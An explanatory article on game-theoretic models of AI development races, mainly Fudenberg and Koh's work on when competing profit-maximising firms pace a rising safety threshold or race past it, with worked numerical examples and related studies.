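# Why profit-maximising AI firms may not slow down: game-theoretic models of capability races with a known safety threshold

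## What question do these models ask, and which ideas do they use?

Game-theoretic models of AI races describe developers who compete to build more capable systems and, by competing, raise the risk of a disaster. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have long used it to analyse firms racing for a patent, and the newer models add a danger that all the racers share.

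Drew Fudenberg, an economist at MIT, and Andrew Koh, an economist at Columbia University, wrote two working papers on when two competing firms stop at the edge of a known danger without being forced to, and when they race on. In their simplified models, each firm has a capability level, a single number for how advanced its technology is. A firm earns more as its own level rises and less as its rival's level rises. The higher of the two levels is the capability frontier. If the frontier goes too far, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits, whichever firm pushed it there. Both firms know how the risk depends on capability, and neither gains from the other's ruin, so one might expect them to stop on their own.

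Some developers describe a similar puzzle. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favoured a pause that every competitor would join. However, Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can never start again. The companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down, stop and resume, while safety work gradually makes higher levels of capability safe. Fudenberg's working papers page at MIT Economics dates the companion paper October 2026 and *Racing to Ruin* November 2026. There is also a version of *Racing to Ruin* dated 17 August. The page lists no journal reference for either paper, so the exact conditions in the theorems may still change.

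Both papers assume that each firm cares only about its own profits. A firm earns nothing after a disaster, so it loses exactly the profits it would otherwise have made. Fudenberg and Koh mainly have in mind a disaster that wipes out the industry, but neither firm takes into account harm to anyone outside the two firms. A firm in these models may therefore accept a risk that makes sense for its shareholders but that everyone else would refuse.

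### How a firm prices a disaster

A hazard rate of λ per year means that, if no disaster has happened yet, the probability of one in the next very short interval dt is about λ × dt. If the hazard rate is constant and we divide t years into n short steps, the chance of surviving each step is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of surviving all of them is about (1 − λt/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

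If the hazard is 0.1 per year, the probability of survival is 90 per cent after one year, 61 per cent after five and 37 per cent after ten. The risk of disaster over ten years is 63 per cent, not 100 per cent, because each year's risk of roughly 10 per cent applies only if the firm has survived the previous years.

When the hazard changes over time, its accumulated total replaces λt in the formula. If the hazard starts at zero and climbs by 0.02 each year, the total after ten years is 1, the same as with a constant hazard of 0.1, and the chance of survival is again 37 per cent. After five years, however, the chance of survival is 78 per cent, compared with 61 per cent under the constant hazard. The climbing hazard puts more of the danger late, and a firm that values early profits more than later ones gives less weight to late dangers.

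Economists express a preference for earlier profit through a discount rate, r. A profit of 1 received in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. Flow profit is the profit a firm earns per unit of time, as distinct from a single prize at the end of the race. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a safe flow of 1 per year forever is worth 1/r, or 20. If the flow faces a constant hazard, λ, of 0.1 per year that it will end, its value drops to 1/(r + λ), or about 6.7. The hazard lowers the value by as much as an equal increase in the discount rate would.

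Now let development raise profits. Imagine a single firm with a flow profit of 1. It can stay where it is, in safety, or it can keep developing forever, in which case its profits grow by 12 per cent a year and it faces the hazard of 0.1. Staying put is worth 20. Developing is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.10 − 0.12), about 33. The firm develops, although a disaster is more likely than not within seven years and certain in the long run. With growth of 8 per cent instead, developing is worth about 14, and the firm stays put. The choice turns on whether profits grow faster than the hazard eats into them. (These are invented numbers, not estimates for any real company.)

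So the prospect of total ruin does not stop a profit-maximising firm, even one without a rival, if growth is fast enough in the meantime. If the firm has a rival, it may also continue when it would prefer that both slowed down.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Suppose for now that each firm chooses only once, either to race, developing at maximum speed, or to pace, advancing only as fast as safety work makes higher levels safe. Each cell in the table below gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

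| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A races | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both firms pace, each earns a safe profit of 4. If both race, neither falls behind, but the danger cuts the value of each firm's profit to 3. If only one races, it gets 5, because its lead is worth more to it than the added risk. The firm that paces alone does worst, because it loses ground and is still exposed to any disaster its rival causes.

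A firm's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other firm does. A's best response is to race whether B paces (5 against 4) or races (3 against 2), and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. This game is a prisoner's dilemma because its only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to race, although each would get a higher payoff, 4, if both paced.

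Suppose the other payoffs stay the same but the lone racer gets 3.5 instead of 5, perhaps because the disaster is more likely or the lead is less valuable.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 2, 3.5 |
| A races | 3.5, 2 | 3, 3 |

A now does better to pace if its rival paces, but it still does better to race if its rival races. It is a Nash equilibrium for both firms to pace, and also for both to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together and who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

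Both firms may prefer the equilibrium in which both pace and still not reach it. Suppose A believes that B will pace with probability p. A's average payoff is 2 + 2p from pacing and 3 + 0.5p from racing, so pacing is better only if p exceeds two thirds. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race will therefore race, although it would have earned more by pacing if the rival paces.

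Which game the firms are in determines what could slow them down. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm races even when it is certain that its rival will pace, so reassurance doesn't help and somebody has to change the payoffs. In the assurance game, good evidence that the rival will pace can be enough. Much of the modelling is about which game applies, given how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead is worth.

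*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, argues that the answer changes as disaster becomes more likely. The post is mainly about the United States and China and about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side wins the race and keeps control of its system, it gains W and the other loses W. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides get a doom payoff of −D.

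A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint once q exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at a probability of 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and an assurance game above it. If the rival builds, building is still the better reply at every q below 1, because the risk of doom is there either way and only a builder can win. The crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. The post uses this result to argue against the claim that a treaty could hold only if disaster were much more likely than not. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, also denies that racing is always a country's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the other does.

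The 10 per cent crossover depends heavily on the nine-to-one ratio, so it may not apply to firms. A firm that counts only its own profits can lose no more than it is worth. If winning would double that worth, W and D are equal and the crossover rises to one half. However, a single choice between building and not building leaves out the rival's possible response, which could make racing alone much less attractive.

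In a less comfortable case, known in the post as Deadlock, the payoff from joint racing is 4.5 instead of the 3 in the first table, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Both firms still race, but they now prefer joint racing to joint pacing. They have no coordination problem to solve, so any reason to slow them down must come from other people's interests. The single firm with 12 per cent growth was in much the same position.

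In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that a firm's incentives depend on the level of risk. When the hazard is low relative to the profits from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, "the problem is coordination, not competition", because a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, and both would welcome a joint stop.

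### When firms can watch and respond

A race lasts for years, and a firm can react to what its rival has done. A strategy is therefore a complete plan for what the firm will do in every possible situation, including those the plan is meant to prevent. Each firm's payoff is now the sum of its flow profits along the path that the two plans produce, adjusted for discounting and the chance of survival, rather than a number given in advance.

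Nash equilibrium is too permissive here because it allows outcomes that rest on empty threats. Suppose firm A announces that it will race forever if firm B ever exceeds the safe level. If B believes this and stays within the level, A never has to carry out the threat, and both plans can be best responses to each other. But if B did exceed the level, A might find that racing would hurt it more than holding back. B would foresee this, so it would have no reason to believe the threat.

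A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires each firm's plan to be a best response after every possible history, including histories the firms never expect to see. A threat to race can be part of the equilibrium only if racing would be in the threatening firm's interest when the time came to carry it out. Plans can still depend on what the firms have done in the past. For example, a firm can plan to pace as long as both firms have always paced, and to race forever once either has stopped pacing.

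A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each firm's behaviour depends only on the current state. In a race with a moving safety threshold, the state consists of the two capability levels and the threshold. If two histories lead to the same state, the firms must act the same way after both, even if only one includes a broken promise. A firm can still respond when its rival races ahead, because that changes the state. Economists often use this narrower concept because it shows which outcomes the firms' current positions can sustain without grudges or reputations.

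Around 1980, economists such as Glenn Loury and Jennifer Reinganum modelled how rivalry affects firms' spending on research. Fudenberg, with Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, published a patent-race model in 1983 in which firms respond to each other's progress, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers followed in 1985 and 1987. In this literature, a leader can practise preemption by moving early to secure an advantage. A laggard who sees little chance of winning the patent drops out, though sometimes it leapfrogs the leader instead. These models don't include a disaster that harms both firms. A firm in a patent race can lose its research budget and the prize, but a rival's success cannot destroy the whole industry. When it can, a laggard's withdrawal does not make anyone safe while the leader carries on, and the question becomes how far the frontier advances before both firms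 stop. Earlier AI race models do include a disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), for example, builds on a game in which firms do not observe and respond to each other's moves.

### Whether the danger ends when development stops

The two Fudenberg and Koh papers differ on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* assumes transition risk, which means that only advancing to a new capability level is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest thinking of an unknown level at which disaster strikes. The firms know how likely each level is to be the disastrous one, but not which one it is, and any level they have already passed has proved harmless. If one firm stops, the risk continues as long as the other keeps advancing the frontier. Once both have stopped, the risk immediately falls to zero, and they keep earning from the technology they have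 built.

Under state risk, being at a dangerous capability level is hazardous even if development has stopped. "Cooperating Against Catastrophe" models risk this way. Its safety threshold is the capability level that safety work has made safe so far, and the hazard depends on how far the frontier is above that threshold. If both firms stop above the threshold, the danger continues until safety work raises the threshold to the frontier.

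Suppose two firms stop at a point where the hazard is 0.1 per year. With transition risk, the probability of a later disaster is zero. With state risk, if safety work needs two years to catch up and the hazard falls steadily to zero over that time, the accumulated hazard is half of 2 × 0.1, or 0.1. The firms then face a further 9.5 per cent chance of disaster, even though they have done everything an agreement to stop would require.

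Real dangers do not always fit one category. Fudenberg and Koh's examples of disaster include an AI system that rapidly improves itself beyond human control and one that enables someone to build a deadly pathogen. The first fits transition risk fairly well if the decisive event comes soon after the system crosses some capability level. The second looks more like state risk, because the system stays dangerous as long as people can access it and no defence exists. With that kind of danger, a pause prevents further advances and also gives safety work time to catch up.

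## How does the model of two firms and a rising safety threshold work?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting level plus its speed added up over time, so a firm that races for half a unit of time gains half a unit of capability, and a firm that pauses keeps what it has. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down. Each firm sees the other's capability at all times, although in a later variant of the model, neither firm can see its rival's newest systems.

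The safety threshold rises at a fixed fraction, g, of the speed at which a racing firm's capability grows, with g strictly between 0 and 1. If g were 1 or more, safety work would keep up with a firm at full speed, and no firm would have to choose between speed and safety. If g were 0, staying safe would eventually mean stopping for good.

D is the distance from the threshold up to the capability frontier, and it is negative when the frontier is below the threshold. If the leading firm develops at speed a, D changes at the rate a − g. It grows at 1 − g while the leader races, stays constant while the leader paces, and shrinks at g while the leader pauses. With g at 0.5, a month of racing beyond the threshold takes a month of pausing to undo. With g at 0.1, it takes nine months, because D grows at 0.9 during the race and shrinks at 0.1 during the pause.

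Only the leader's speed affects D, so a trailing firm can neither increase nor reduce the danger. If two firms are tied at the threshold and one pauses while the other races, the frontier moves as it would if both had raced.

### What a pause does to the hazard

The hazard is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is λ₀ + φ(D), where D is the frontier's distance above the threshold. The constant λ₀, which may be zero, is the jump in hazard when the frontier crosses the threshold. The function φ starts at zero, never falls, and is concave, so each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the step before. The hazard can therefore stay constant or rise in a straight line above the threshold, but it cannot rise at an increasing rate.

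Because this is state risk, firms that pause above the threshold stay in danger until it catches up with them. Suppose the hazard is 6.41 × D, as in Fudenberg and Koh's base example, and two tied firms pause at a distance D of 0.1 above the threshold. The hazard is then 0.64 per unit of time, and the threshold, rising at 0.5, needs 0.2 units of time to reach them. The hazard falls steadily to zero over the wait and adds up to 0.064, a 6 per cent chance of disaster during the pause. If the firms pause at a distance of 0.3, the initial hazard and the waiting time are both three times as large. The accumulated hazard is therefore nine times as large and the chance of disaster during the pause is 44 per cent, which gives a firm that expects to pause eventually good reason not to delay.

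In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), from which they take the term "state risk", argues that once a risky technology exists, further development can lower the total risk by speeding up technical solutions and by making society rich enough to pay for safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is then usually above zero. If safety work depends on progress at the frontier in this way, a pause would also slow the threshold's rise, and Fudenberg and Koh's model overstates how effective pausing is.

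The error could also run the other way. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs use part of their computing power to build up safety knowledge. Half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share that goes to safety. That share is normally 5 per cent, with another 50 per cent going to capability research. A lab that moved all its capability research into safety would therefore learn a little over twice as fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause of this kind. In both of Gan's models, safety knowledge reduces the hazard but never to zero, so there is no level at which firms are completely safe. Fudenberg and Koh need such a level, since pacing along the threshold is attractive largely because it is free of risk.

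### What development earns

Until a disaster occurs, a firm's flow profit is e^(αA_own − βA_rival), where A_own is the firm's own capability, A_rival is its rival's, and α > β > 0.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the base example |
|---|---|---|
| α | rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β | rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit | 1 |
| r | discount rate | 3 |
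| g | speed of the safety threshold | 0.5 |
| κ | hazard per unit of distance above the threshold | about 6.41 |

With these values, a firm that gains 0.1 of capability while its rival gains none earns 22 per cent more. If only the rival gains 0.1, the firm earns about 10 per cent less. If both gain 0.1, each earns about 11 per cent more.

Because β is positive, a firm gains from getting ahead and loses from falling behind. Because α is greater than β, the firms also profit from advancing together, so both give up some profit if they slow down together, even if neither falls behind. If α equalled β, two tied firms would earn the same at every capability level, so they would give up nothing by stopping together.

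The exponential form simplifies the problem because an equal advance by both firms multiplies their profits by the same factor wherever they start. Two firms tied at the threshold therefore face the same choice at a high capability level as at a low one, except that the amounts at stake are larger. Fudenberg and Koh can then divide every value by the firm's current flow profit and work with distances instead of absolute levels. The drawback is that the reward for progress never diminishes, since each further unit of capability multiplies profit by the same factor.

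The last condition is that the discount rate r exceeds α − β, the rate at which tied firms' profits grow when they race. Otherwise, a race without any danger would have infinite value, and comparing it with other plans would make little sense.

### The value of pacing and the value of racing

Start from a safety tie, with both firms exactly at the threshold. If they pace, both capabilities grow at g, so after time t each firm's profit is e^(g(α − β)t) times what it was at the start. The hazard stays at zero. Discounting multiplies the profit by e^(−rt), and adding up over all future time gives the value of joint pacing:

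P(0) = 1/[r − g(α − β)]

The zero in brackets is the starting distance from the threshold. In the base example, P(0) is 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400.

If both firms race instead, profits grow at α − β, twice as fast as under pacing in the base example, but the frontier is at a distance of (1 − g)t after time t. The hazard accumulated by then is

Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ((1 − g)s) ds

and the value of joint racing is

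R(0) = ∫₀^∞ exp[−(r − α + β)t − Λ(t)] dt

In the base example, Λ(t) is about 1.60 × t², and the integral comes to 0.345. Without danger, racing would be worth 1/(3 − 2 + 1), or 0.500, which is more than pacing. The danger reduces that value by almost a third, which makes racing worth less than pacing. Both firms would therefore prefer to pace together, but each controls only its own speed.

These values are in units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. A value of 0.400 means that the firm's whole future is worth as much as earning its current profit for 0.4 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh do not say how many years a unit lasts. If it were ten years, the discount rate would be 30 per cent a year, and pacing would be worth four years of current profit. If it were thirty years, the discount rate would be a more ordinary 10 per cent, but a firm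 racing against a rival that stood still would increase its profits by less than 7 per cent a year, which is too slow to describe a leading AI company. The numbers illustrate the formulas and are not estimates. Fudenberg and Koh chose the slope κ so that racing and pacing can both be equilibria.

### The effective hazard

The hazard in a race changes as the frontier pulls away from the threshold, which makes different technologies hard to compare. Fudenberg and Koh replace the whole profile with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value, R(0). Under a constant hazard λ, racing would be worth 1/(r − α + β + λ). Setting this equal to R(0) and solving for λ gives

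effective hazard = 1/R(0) − (r − α + β)

In the base example this is 2.9 − 2, or 0.9. The actual hazard starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 per unit of time, so it passes 0.9 after just over a quarter of a unit and reaches 3.2 after one unit.

The effective hazard is also an average of the hazards along the race, with each date weighted by the share of the race's total value that the firm expects to earn then. A less patient firm gives late hazards less weight, so it has a lower effective hazard with the same technology. If r rises from 3 to 4 in the base example, the effective hazard falls from 0.90 to about 0.74. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that constant at any discount rate.

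Two races with the same effective hazard can have different chances of disaster, so the effective hazard can't be used to forecast disaster. A constant hazard of 0.9 gives a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, while the rising hazard in the base example, which has the same effective hazard, gives an 80 per cent chance. A firm at the threshold is indifferent between these two races, even though the difference should matter to anyone who cares about the disaster itself.

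### The racing profile and the pacing profile

Fudenberg and Koh's main results concern two pairs of strategies, which they call profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed, however far the frontier is above the threshold and whichever firm leads.

The pacing profile is more complicated because it must specify what the firms do from every starting position. It is defined for cases where joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing (P(0) ≥ R(0)).

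Tied firms race while they are below the threshold, since they can do so safely, and keep pace with it once they reach it. If they are above it by less than a cutoff distance, they pause until it catches up. If they are further above it, they race forever. At the cutoff, waiting and racing are worth the same to the firms, and there is only one such distance because the hazard is concave.

In the base example, the cutoff is about 0.65. Firms that paused there would have to wait about 1.3 units of time and would have only a 7 per cent chance of surviving until the threshold arrived, so they prefer to collect growing profits while they can. The pacing profile therefore leads to safety only if firms start close enough to safety.

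When one firm is strictly behind, it races until it catches up, if it ever does. The leader knows this and chooses its best reply. It can wait immediately, race to some greater distance above the threshold and wait there, or race forever. If it races forever, the rival never catches up, because neither firm can go faster than 1. Fudenberg and Koh call the decision to wait accommodation, because it lets the rival catch up. Waiting means pacing if the leader is at the threshold and pausing if it is above. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for a tie from which both firms can continue safely.

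Suppose the leader and the threshold are both at 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. The leader paces at 0.5 while the follower races at 1, so the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time, when the threshold has risen to 0.30. Until then, the leader's progress raises its profit as fast as the follower's lowers it, so the leader's profit stays flat. After that, both firms pace. This plan is worth 0.370 times the leader's current profit, compared with 0.345 times for racing forever.

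Whether the leader accommodates depends on what it expects to happen after the firms meet. Accommodation is worthwhile here because both firms pace from then on under the pacing profile.

### Which path a strategy allows

A strategy in this model gives a speed for every state. In continuous time, this may not determine what happens. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm paces when its capability exactly equals the threshold and races otherwise. Both firms start below the threshold and race until they reach it.

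The firms might then pace along the threshold forever, which is perfectly safe, or race straight through it into ever greater danger. Both paths are consistent with the same strategy. Firms that race through are at the threshold for only an instant, and their speed at a single instant has no effect on their capability. At every other moment they are away from the threshold, where the strategy is to race.

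If the firms start at a capability of 0 and advance at a rate of 1, while the safety threshold starts at 0.2 and rises at a rate g of 0.5, the firms reach the threshold after 0.4 units of time. After one unit, their capability is 0.7 if they slow down to stay at the threshold and 1.0 if they continue at the same speed.

Other continuous-time games have the same difficulty. *Strategies in Deterministic Totally-Ordered-Time Games* (Kawamori, 2022) explains that some combinations of strategies produce several paths and others produce none. Earlier researchers dealt with this by restricting the strategies, for example by requiring each player to keep its action unchanged for a short time after any history.

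Fudenberg and Koh instead define which paths a pair of strategies allows. At each state, the firms may move at any average of the speeds their strategies prescribe there or arbitrarily close by. In the example, this allows any speed from g to 1 at the threshold, so both paths remain possible. Each firm then values a pair of strategies by the allowed path that is best for that firm. In the base example, this path is pacing along the threshold.

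Under such a generous rule, the two firms could count on different paths, so Fudenberg and Koh accept an equilibrium outcome only if a single path gives both firms the values they count on. A firm that considers changing its strategy may also count on the best path that the change would allow. An equilibrium must therefore hold even if every possible deviation turns out as well as it can for the firm that deviates.

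## When is racing an equilibrium, and when can firms pace each other?

Whether two firms race or pace depends on how the effective hazard compares with the profit growth from racing. The table applies the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1 to the racing and pacing profiles. "Equilibrium" in the table means Markov perfect equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | In the base example | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
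|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | No equilibrium has the firms pace forever from a safety tie |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to one of them | 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The base example has an effective hazard of 0.9, so the racing and pacing profiles are both equilibria. The theorem covers only these two profiles, so it rules out the racing profile above the upper cutoff but doesn't show that pacing is the only equilibrium left.

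Each cutoff is a difference between two profit growth rates, which a firm compares with the effective hazard. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster each firm's profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is how much faster a firm's profits grow if it races instead of pacing against a rival that races whatever happens.

The upper cutoff exceeds the lower one by (1 − g)β, the growth each firm loses when its rival races instead of pacing. Firms choosing a speed together would count that loss, but a firm choosing alone takes its rival's speed as given. If β were zero, neither firm's progress would hurt the other's profits, so the two cutoffs would coincide and both profiles would be equilibria only at that point.

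### Why pacing fails at low hazard

Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety threshold and one decides to race forever. No firm can develop faster than that, so its rival can match its capability but never exceed it. The racing firm therefore sets the frontier at every date, and the hazard is the same as if both firms were racing. Its own capability is also the same as under joint racing, and its rival's is the same or lower, so its profit at each date is at least as high as under joint racing.

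So a firm at a safety tie can guarantee itself R(0), the value of joint racing, however its rival responds. Permanent pacing gives it P(0). If R(0) is greater than P(0), either firm does better by leaving the pacing path, whatever the other promises or threatens.

R(0) is 1/(r − α + β + effective hazard) and P(0) is 1/[r − g(α − β)]. R(0) is larger when its denominator is smaller. The discount rate r cancels from that comparison, so R(0) exceeds P(0) when the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β).

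If the effective hazard is 0.4 and the other values are as in the base example, joint racing is worth 1/2.4, or 0.417, and joint pacing is worth 0.400. This is the Deadlock case from section 1, in which each firm earns more by racing and also prefers joint racing to joint pacing.

"Low hazard" here means low relative to the profits from racing, so the danger can still be very large. If the hazard rises linearly with distance above the threshold, an effective hazard of 0.4 corresponds to a slope of about 2.2. The chance of disaster is then 42 per cent within one unit of time and 89 per cent within two. As with the single firm in section 1, fast growth in the meantime makes the risk worth taking for the firms, and the loss falls on everyone else.

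### Why pacing can hold at higher hazard

Above the lower cutoff, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Joint pacing may still not be an equilibrium, because a firm might do even better by racing while its rival paces.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.6 above the threshold, and each firm must choose once and for all, at a safety tie, whether to race or pace. If the other values are the same as in the base example, the payoffs would be as follows, with firm A's listed first.

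| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.278, 0.476 |
| A races | 0.476, 0.278 | 0.385, 0.385 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same is true at every constant hazard strictly between the two cutoffs.

However, in Fudenberg and Koh's model the firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is strictly behind races until it catches up. If A tries to break away from a safety tie, B matches its speed at once, so no lead opens. A would then get 0.385 from joint racing, not the 0.476 from being the only firm to race. Joint pacing is worth 0.400, so A keeps pacing.

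B races because it is behind, and catching up raises its profits without adding to the danger. It doesn't need to want to punish A or remember what A did. Instant observation therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something much closer to an assurance game.

### A leader that slows down alone

Joint racing is also an equilibrium between the cutoffs, even though both firms would prefer joint pacing. At an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.345 from joint racing, about 14 per cent less than the 0.400 from joint pacing. The leader from section 2 illustrates why a firm may not escape by slowing down first. It stands at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, which earns it about 35 per cent more than its rival.

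If the leader paces, its racing rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and until then the leader earns a flat profit in safety. Discounted at a rate of 3, that profit is worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3, or 0.150.

If the rival keeps racing, the leader does best to race too, because the rival now sets the frontier and slowing further would not make anyone safer. Both firms then race from the threshold, which is worth 0.345 at that date and 0.189 after discounting. In total, slowing down alone is worth 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start.

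If the rival instead paces once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370, as in section 2. The leader's action during the first 0.2 units of time is the same in both cases, so whether slowing down is worthwhile depends entirely on what the rival does afterwards.

The next table repeats the calculation at three levels of effective hazard. All values are multiples of the leader's current profit.

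| Effective hazard | Race from the start | Slow alone, then race | Slow until level, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.379 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.370 |

At 0.4, the leader doesn't slow down even if it is certain that its rival would then pace. At 0.9, it slows down only if it expects the rival to pace. At 1.1, it slows down even when it knows the rival will race, because it values a short period without danger more than the lead it gives up.

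At 0.9, the leader loses about 0.005 by slowing down if the rival keeps racing and gains about 0.025 if the rival paces. If it treated the rival's response as a simple bet, it would slow down at any probability of pacing above about 17 per cent. The racing equilibrium holds because each firm is certain that the other will race. In this example, a little doubt could be enough to break it, because the leader risks only a small lead and can resume racing as soon as the rival is level. A little doubt would not be enough in every example.

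The follower has no reason to slow down before it catches up, because the leader would then have to wait longer for it and would find waiting less attractive. A follower that wants a joint slowdown should therefore race until it is level with the leader, which an observer could easily mistake for a refusal to cooperate.

### Why the racing profile fails at high hazard

The last row of the table contains the idea behind the upper cutoff. Suppose a leader at the threshold paces for a short time h, too short for its racing rival to catch up, and then resumes racing. Compared with racing throughout, it gains

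(1 − e^(−Bh)) × [1/B − R(0)]

where B is r + β − gα. The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on the second. The term 1/B is what pacing would be worth to a leader so far ahead that its racing rival never caught up. In the base example B is 3, and 1/B is 0.333. A brief slowdown pays whenever racing is worth less than that, which happens when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, or 1.

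A firm needs a lead to do this. If it is exactly level with a rival that always races, slowing down gives up profit without reducing the danger, however high the hazard. Two firms at a safety tie could therefore each race, believing the other will never slow down, and neither would gain by changing only its own plan. It may then seem odd that the racing profile ever stops being an equilibrium.

Above the upper cutoff, the racing profile is not a Markov perfect equilibrium, which requires each firm's plan to be a best response from every state, including states in which one firm is ahead. Under the racing profile, each firm plans to race even when it leads, but a leader at the threshold would not carry out that plan. A firm that believes a rational rival will race no matter what is therefore mistaken, just as it would be if it believed an empty threat.

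The result therefore depends on firms reasoning about situations they may never reach. Firms that only extrapolate from each other's current behaviour could keep racing side by side at a hazard well above the cutoff.

### Unwilling to slow down, or unable to do it alone

Below the lower cutoff, two firms may race because each gains from the race. Between the cutoffs, both would do better by pacing each other, but they may still race because neither wants to be the only one to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* points out that this kind of strategic risk-taking can arise even when firms are patient and have no special taste for risk.

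What firms and their employees say can fit either situation. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies describe intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. A firm between the cutoffs would see its position this way. But a firm below the lower cutoff could also say it is under competitive pressure, and employees may want a slower pace for reasons unrelated to their employer's profits. A company's actions would be better evidence than these statements if it had good reason to think its rivals would slow down too.

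Firms face a similar trap in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the firms may prefer a slower, safer race but find it hard to slow down on their own.

Theorem 1 does not predict which equilibrium two firms between the cutoffs will reach. An experiment gives some idea of how people behave in a repeated race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the participant's own chance of a setback if that participant won or tied the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a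 20 per cent chance of ending at each further round.

The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers had expected participants to choose safe development more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The opponent's previous choice mattered more. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who chose it in the first round also tended to choose it later.

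This is roughly what we would expect if early moves shape expectations, which then sustain themselves. The evidence is limited, though. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, so another experiment is needed to confirm them. The risk in their race was also private, meaning that a participant's unsafe choice could not ruin the opponent. The experiment therefore leaves out the shared disaster that gives Fudenberg and Koh's firms a reason to pace each other.

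### How large a lead a firm will give up

The pacing profile is an equilibrium everywhere above the lower cutoff, but firms following it don't always pace. If one firm has a large lead, its best reply under that profile may be to race.

For a leader at the threshold with a lead of G, accommodating its rival immediately is worth

1/B + [P(0) − 1/B] × e^(−BG/(1 − g))

times its current profit. As the lead grows, the exponential term shrinks, because the rival takes longer to catch up and the benefits of joint pacing arrive later. The next table uses this formula to find the lead at which accommodating at once is worth exactly as much as racing forever. The other values are those of the base example.

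| Effective hazard | Lead at which the leader is indifferent | Leader's profit as a multiple of its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 1 or more | None, it always prefers to accommodate | Any |

At an effective hazard of 0.6, pacing is an equilibrium for two equal firms, but a leader that earns 20 per cent more than its rival would rather race forever than wait. At 0.9, a leader would wait for a rival with half its profit but not for one with a third. Between the cutoffs, the same technology can therefore lead to pacing between firms that are about equally advanced and to a race between unequal ones. At or above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold waits no matter how large its lead is.

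The decision is harder for a leader already above the threshold, because it has to pause instead of pacing. Its rival then closes the gap at full speed, which in the base example is twice as fast as when the leader paces. The danger also continues until the threshold catches up with the leader.

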